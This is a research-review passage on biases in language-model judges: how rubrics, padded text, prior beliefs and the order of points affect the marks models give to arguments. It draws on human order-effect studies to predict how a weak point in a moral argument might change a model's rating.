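A rubric, the set of standards a grader uses to award marks, may protect against padding, depending on what it contains. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 mark answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The rubrics could include the official answer and detailed criteria for partial marks. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. After comparing the different writers, however, Lin found no evidence that the judges rewarded length itself.

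Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria hardly changed the marks. When Lin also removed the official answer, the marks rose by 7.4% of the maximum and the judges agreed with one another much less, so nearly all of the rubrics' effect came from the official answer.

Moral arguments have no official answer. Six of Lin's questions, mostly free-form writing, had no published marking guidance beyond, at most, a reference answer. The judges gave all six writers similar marks on these questions, with a standard deviation between answers of 0.043 of full marks, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 on the other questions. If judges barely distinguish between whole essays, a test of one added sentence could easily find no effect.

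Scoring against a rubric does not always remove the association between length and score either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, answers twice as long scored 0.59 points higher on a rubric for one set of questions. But nobody added filler to these answers, so the longer ones may have contained more useful advice.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did add it. They had five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, choose the better of two summaries of a document. Most of their tests used two paraphrases by the same model, so that neither summary was better. They then added fluent but redundant text to one summary and compared three ways of judging:

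- **Direct verdict.** The judge chose a summary or called a tie, and briefly explained why.
- **Listed criteria.** The judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- **Evidence first.** The judge wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them. It could not change these notes later, and it had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

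The table shows the range across the five models. The first column of figures counts only changes in the distribution of verdicts, so its percentages can be high even when the overall effect is small.

| Way of judging | Share of the change that favoured the padded summary | Rise in verdicts for the padded summary | Ties before padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 35–70% | 4–11 points | 0% |
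| Listed criteria | 90–97% | 9–14 points | 71–84% |
| Evidence first | 0–18% | 0–2 points | 82–94% |

Listing criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding, even though conciseness was one of the criteria. This is consistent with Soumik's results, where most scores rose under the combined method. Tapwal and colleagues suspect that judges give longer texts higher scores and then describe the length as detail, and a criterion such as completeness makes the higher scores easy to justify.

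Having judges record their evidence before judging almost removed the effect. If a judge has to quote the support for each note, a sentence that repeats earlier content adds nothing new to record. But the method also made judges more willing to call a tie, and a judge that always called a tie would appear perfectly resistant to padding. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called ties on 94 and 92 of them, so ties were usually right here. The method still has to be tested on padded pairs in which one text is better. The researchers report no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences between models may be noise.

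For a moral argument, the equivalent would be to have the model list the distinct reasons before it grades the argument. "The stranger may die" and "the stranger could lose their life" should then become one entry. Anna's errand at the pharmacy would get its own entry, and the model would still have to decide how little it is worth. So the method is likely to work better against redundant points than against weak ones.

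### Noticing a weakness and ignoring it

Marks also depend on whether the model already accepts the conclusion. For *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims that were false, harmful or matters of opinion. They asked 15 models to rate how persuasive the arguments were, from 1 to 7.

Some of the texts were assertions with no evidence. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a score of 6, while human raters gave both a 1. Averaged over harmful or false claims, the gap between opposite assertions was as large as 3.4 points, depending on the model and the prompt. The gap remained under all four prompts the researchers tried, including one that told the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed.

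Zahraei and colleagues then examined the reasoning that eight models wrote when they gave a bare assertion a score of at least 5. In 88% of these failures, the model acknowledged that the claim lacked evidence but still gave it a high score. For example, one model wrote that an assertion lacked "supporting evidence or elaboration" but rated it 6, reasoning that it was a generally accepted truth. In another 11%, the model cited vague expert support that the sentence did not contain, and in 1% it cited specific sources that were not there.

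A high score for a true assertion can make sense, since people are easily persuaded of what they already believe. To separate belief from truth, the researchers invented a person, Soriel Anvik, and trained a model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. These changes were among the largest, and the average shifts were about one point. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. Because Anvik does not exist, the model could not have become more accurate about him.

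Agreement also affected the marks for whole essays. Gemma-2-9B marked well-written essays 3.4 points lower when they argued for harmful claims, while Llama-3.1-8B marked them only 0.24 points lower. Gemma's marks therefore partly measure its agreement with the conclusion.

These results suggest how padding might affect a moral argument that a model already agrees with, but only by inference, because Zahraei and colleagues did not add weak points to stronger arguments. Suppose a model agrees that Anna should drive to the hospital and would give the bare conclusion a 6. Padding can then raise the mark by at most one point. The model may criticize the pharmacy errand as a poor reason and still give a high mark. In that case the weak point would do little harm, and the criticism would not show that the mark had fallen. If the model rejected the conclusion, the mark would already be low, and the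 model could cite the errand to justify it. Padding would affect the mark most when the model had no firm view.

The averaging rule, by contrast, predicts that a weak point can lower a model's judgment more when the model already agrees more strongly. Missing evidence is also easier to overlook than a stated bad reason, so models may penalize padding more than bare assertions.

A model may also give a low score to a moral claim that it would presumably accept. Gemma-2-9B gave 7 to the statement that Black people should be allowed to own property, but 1 to the same statement about white people, with the explanation that it perpetuated racism. The low score seems to reflect what such a statement might imply about the speaker. A weak point with an unfortunate implication could therefore lower an argument's score even if the model agreed with the conclusion.

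## Where the padding is placed

An ordinary mean doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so under the averaging rule in its simplest form a weak point does the same harm wherever it stands. But people and models take in an argument from beginning to end, and the opinion they have reached by the middle may affect what they make of the next point. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of this process:

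Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Sₖ₋₁ is the listener's opinion before point *k*, and Sₖ is the opinion after it. The point has a value s(xₖ) and a weight wₖ. The listener compares the point's value with a reference value, R. When people average, R is their current opinion, Sₖ₋₁. When they add, R is zero and a point's value is its distance from neutral, positive if it supports the conclusion and negative if it opposes it.

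### Strong then weak, weak then strong

The listener in the earlier example starts at 50 and hears a strong reason worth 80 and a weak point worth 55. If every point has a weight of 0.5, an averaging listener moves halfway from the current opinion to the value of each new point. The strong reason raises the opinion from 50 to 65, and the weak point then lowers it to 60. In the reverse order, the weak point raises the opinion to 52.5 and the strong reason raises it to 66.25. An adding listener adds half of +30 and half of +5, ending at 67.5 in either order.

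| Points, in order | Averaging in sequence | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 65 | 65 |
| Strong, weak | 60 | 67.5 |
| Weak, strong | 66.25 | 67.5 |
| Strong, strong | 72.5 | 80 |
| Strong, strong, weak | 63.75 | 82.5 |
| Strong, weak, strong | 70 | 82.5 |
| Weak, strong, strong | 73.1 | 82.5 |

Averaging in sequence therefore predicts that a weak point lowers agreement most when it comes at the end. At the start, it raises agreement slightly, because its value of 55 is above the opening opinion. An irrelevant point worth 50 would change nothing at the start and lower agreement by 7.5 points at the end. Shaw and colleagues put all their distractors before the moral case, where this version of averaging predicts that neutral text won't lower agreement. It therefore doesn't easily explain Llama's large drop.

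However, the prediction depends on the weights. If the second point has a weight of one third instead of a half, the listener ends at 61.7 in both orders, which is the ordinary mean. If attention fades faster and the second weight is only 0.2, the listener ends at 63 when the strong point comes first and at 58 when the weak point comes first, so the weak point does more harm at the start.

Hogarth and Einhorn also let the weight depend on the current opinion. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) explains that the more someone already believes a claim, the less supporting information raises that belief and the more opposing information lowers it. Under the adding rule, each supporting point then closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to full agreement. If the strong reason closes 30% of that distance and the weak point 5%, agreement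 that starts at 50 out of 100 ends at 100 − (50 × 0.7 × 0.95) = 66.75 in either order.

A weak point backfires when the listener counts it as opposing information, which lowers belief more when belief is already high. Backfiring and averaging therefore both predict that a weak point does more harm at the end of an argument. The two explanations differ at the start, where averaging predicts that a weak point raises belief slightly and backfiring predicts that it lowers belief.

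### Human judgments, step by step and at the end

In *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, Lopes (1981) tested these two orders directly. In one experiment, 39 students judged which of two faults a milling machine had. One fault made about 75% of its parts too large, and the other made about 75% too small. The students saw a sample of ten parts, rated which fault was more likely, and revised the rating after a second sample.

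A sample with nine large parts is strong evidence of the first fault. A sample with six large parts and four small ones is weaker evidence, but it is still nine times as probable under the first fault as under the second, so the rating should rise whichever sample comes second. Students revised in the right direction 92% of the time when the stronger sample came second, but only 25% of the time when the weaker one did. Another experiment, in which the alternative was a normal machine, gave similar results.

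Lopes doubts that anyone computes an average. In her account, people turn the first sample into a position on the scale, then shift that position towards the value of the new sample, no longer comparing the samples themselves. In one of her examples, students saw one large part and nine small ones, and rated the chance of the "too large" fault at 0.09 on average. After they saw eight more large parts and two more small ones, their average rating rose to 0.59. The correct probability was 0.10, because the two samples together contain nine large parts and eleven small ones.

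This is the closest human test of a weak point placed after a strong one, but its weak samples, like the added beads in Shanteau's task, contained some evidence for the other side. A weak moral reason, such as Anna's errand at the pharmacy, contains no such evidence that a reader could see.

Final ratings in the experiment with two faults were also more extreme when the stronger sample came last, which psychologists call a recency effect. Hogarth and Einhorn's model doesn't predict this if people add up the evidence. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) says the model predicts that order won't affect auditors when all the evidence points the same way. Lopes's students apparently averaged the evidence rather than adding it.

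Much of the later work concerns conflicting evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect for such evidence, meaning that later items had more influence. The effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, and training did not remove it. This finding is more relevant to an argument that ends with an objection than to one padded with minor points in its own favour.

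All these results come from people who revise their opinion as they go. People who read a whole argument before giving one answer may behave differently. For a short series of simple items, Hogarth and Einhorn expected a single final judgment to favour early material (a primacy effect), because the first item sets the starting point and the rest only adjust it. The best-known example is Solomon Asch's 1946 work, in which students read a list of someone's traits and formed a better impression when the favourable traits came first. But *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that when people hear two persuasive opinions in turn, the first has more influence in some studies and the last in others.

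Listeners' expectations of an advocate could also matter. If they expect the strongest point first, as most of Barnett and colleagues' participants did, they will take an opening with the pharmacy errand as a sign that Anna's defender has nothing better. They would not be surprised to hear the same errand last, after the good reasons have run out. On this account, a weak point does more harm at the start than at the end, whereas averaging in sequence predicts the opposite. But listeners should become less suspicious once they hear the strong reason, so the effect may show only if the experimenter asks for a judgment before the end.

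### Why models may favour early material

A chatbot normally receives the whole argument in one message and answers once, which resembles an end-of-sequence judgment. Asking it for a rating after every point would make the task step by step, but its earlier ratings would remain in the conversation, and Huang and Zhang found that models often stick to what looks like their own previous answer.

Most chatbots use causal attention, so each token can draw information only from the tokens before it. The first sentence of an argument can therefore influence how the model processes everything that follows, while the last sentence can influence only the answer. To study how this combines with training, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from its beginning, and models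 that had to recall only the last few items did better on the most recent ones. When two GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, they recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle".

A model that could read the list in both directions showed no advantage for early items, which suggests that reading in one direction is part of the cause. Another part is the attention sink, a tendency of many attention heads to put most of their weight on the first token regardless of its content. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the early advantage and worsened recall of the list as a whole, but did not significantly affect recall of the last few items. Attention can't be the only cause of the early advantage, since *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports it in models that keep a running summary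 of what they have read instead of using attention.

These findings concern recall, and a model can recall a weak point perfectly and still give it too much or too little weight. The loss in the middle also shrinks with scale and training. The largest model that Salvatore and colleagues trained, with about a billion parameters, recalled nearly every item. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that further training on long texts greatly reduced the problem in a Hunyuan model. Before that training, the problem had affected facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. A model is unlikely to lose the middle of a moral argument of a few hundred words in this way.

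### Two documents that disagree

In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) measured how much the order of two documents affects a model's choice between their recommendations. Gemma 4-e4b, a small model from Google, read two short documents that recommended different answers, such as the project-management methods Agile and Waterfall. In the main comparison, one document was an official guideline and the other a recent team update. Fitch tested each of 13 word pairs in four versions, combining both document orders with both ways of assigning the words to the documents. Averaging over the four versions cancels any bias the model has toward one of the words.

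The results are in nats, a unit for the natural logarithm of the odds. A shift of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, which would take an undecided model from 50% to 73%. The way the documents presented their sources shifted the answer by 1.054 nats towards the recent update, which would take an undecided model to 74%. The order of the documents shifted it by 0.265 nats towards the first one, which would take an undecided model to 57%.

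The four-to-one ratio comes from that one wording. With a repeated phrase such as "is Agile" in the documents, the effect of the source was only about half as large, and the ratio fell to roughly 2.5 to one. Gemma favoured the first document on average in all ten combinations of headers and sentences, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 nats. Some of this fivefold spread may come from the experiment's design. When the two documents used different sentences, Fitch averaged over both ways of assigning the sentences to the documents, which could have made the position effect look smaller than it did when the sentences were identical and could not be swapped.

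If this carries over to padding, the phrase that introduces a weak point ("most importantly" or "a minor advantage is") could matter more than its position. It may not carry over, because Gemma was choosing between rivals, while a weak point added to an argument supports the same conclusion as the strong one.

### Favourable traits first or last

Asch's experiment comes closer to a single argument, because all the material concerns one person. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted it for three chat models by generating 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, three good and three bad, but one description began with the good traits and the other with the bad. The models either chose between the two candidates or rated each from 1 to 5 in a separate prompt.

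| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice: good traits first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Choice: bad traits first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Choice: no preference or refusal | 3.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Rating: higher with good traits first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Rating: higher with bad traits first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Rating: equal | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-4o favoured the candidate whose good traits came first when it compared the two. When the models rated each candidate separately, all three more often favoured the one whose good traits came last, though GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both the same score.

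Hämäläinen describes Asch's participants as comparing two candidates. But according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the original experiments, Asch gave the two orders to separate groups of students (34 and 24 in one experiment, 46 and 53 in another). The models' separate ratings are therefore a better match for Asch's design, and in those ratings the models did the opposite of his students.

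They also better match the case where a model judges a padded argument by itself. If a model gives more weight to whatever comes last, a weak point would do more harm at the end. But the bad traits counted against the candidate, whereas a weak point is supposed to count slightly in favour of the conclusion. All three models are also now old.

GPT-4o's reversal could also help explain why studies of order disagree. Gemma favoured the first of two documents, while most of the legal judges with a clear preference in Suttle and Lillis's test favoured the party presented second. An order effect found when a model chooses between two sides may not hold when the same model judges a single argument.

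### Debates in a new order

Order may also affect how well a model can tell strong arguments from weak ones. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in transcripts from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and from DebatePedia, an online collection of debates, by strength. They compared the rankings with scores from a formula that raises an argument's score for each argument that supports it and lowers it for each one that attacks it. They then shuffled the arguments into five random orders without changing which supported or attacked which.

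This test covered only Llama 3 70B. The table shows the correlation between the model's ranking and the formula's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Prompt | DebatePedia, original order | DebatePedia, new orders | *Twelve Angry Men*, original order | *Twelve Angry Men*, new orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
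| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Three examples with reasoning | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Reordering lowered the correlation in seven of these eight comparisons, although some of the drops are no larger than the variation between random orders. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that models rely on a debate's natural order to tell which arguments respond to which.

The formula gives every argument the same starting strength, so an argument that nobody attacks or supports keeps a middling score however good or bad it is. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can follow the structure of a debate, not whether it notices a weak reason. In a list of reasons for driving to the hospital, a weak point could move without separating many connected claims. It would disrupt the argument more between two steps in a chain of reasoning, such as the claim that no ambulance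 can come and the claim that the stranger may die.

The researchers also checked how accurately four models ranked DebatePedia arguments from each quarter of the debate in its original order. With examples and reasoning, the correlations from the first quarter to the last were 0.41, 0.72, 0.67 and 0.51. The models ranked arguments from the middle quarters most accurately, the opposite of what "lost in the middle" would suggest.

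### One paragraph or a conversation

Cisneros-Velarde presented the same lists of arguments to the models in two ways, either together in a paragraph or as a conversation in which the model appeared to agree with each argument in turn. The conversation resembles a step-by-step judgment, but the experimenter wrote the model's answers. The table shows the rise, in percentage points, in the share of 30 questions on which each model took the suggested side.

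| Model | Yes/no: conversation | Yes/no: paragraph | Agree/disagree: conversation | Agree/disagree: paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.3 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.3 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |

Cisneros-Velarde finds that the conversation worked better overall when the models had to say "I agree" or "I disagree", and suggests that both formats invite a personal point of view. On the direct questions in the table, the average rise was only slightly larger with the conversation (35 points) than with the paragraph (31), and the paragraph worked much better on Mistral. But the format alone changed gpt-oss's result on yes/no questions by 43 points. Researchers who put the strong reason in one message and the weak point in another could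 easily mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the padding.

### Predictions for a moral argument

None of these studies moved a weak point to different places within a single moral argument. Cisneros-Velarde's questions are the closest in subject matter, but he did not vary the order of the arguments. Lopes used the most similar design, but had people judge samples of machine parts.

The closest evidence for a model that reads one padded argument and rates its agreement comes from the separate ratings of job candidates. They suggest that a weak point does more harm at the end, but this is a guess based on three old models and on conflicting traits. The results for Gemma suggest that the effect will be modest and will change with the wording, so a test with a single template could find an effect of almost any size.

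Moving a weak point can also change where the conclusion falls. If Anna's defender finishes with "so she should drive the stranger to hospital", adding the pharmacy errand after that sentence means the conclusion no longer comes last. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, repeating the conclusion once made Qwen2.5-7B much easier to persuade, so the conclusion's position may matter too. To test the weak point's position separately, an experimenter would have to keep the conclusion in the same place and move the errand only among the reasons.
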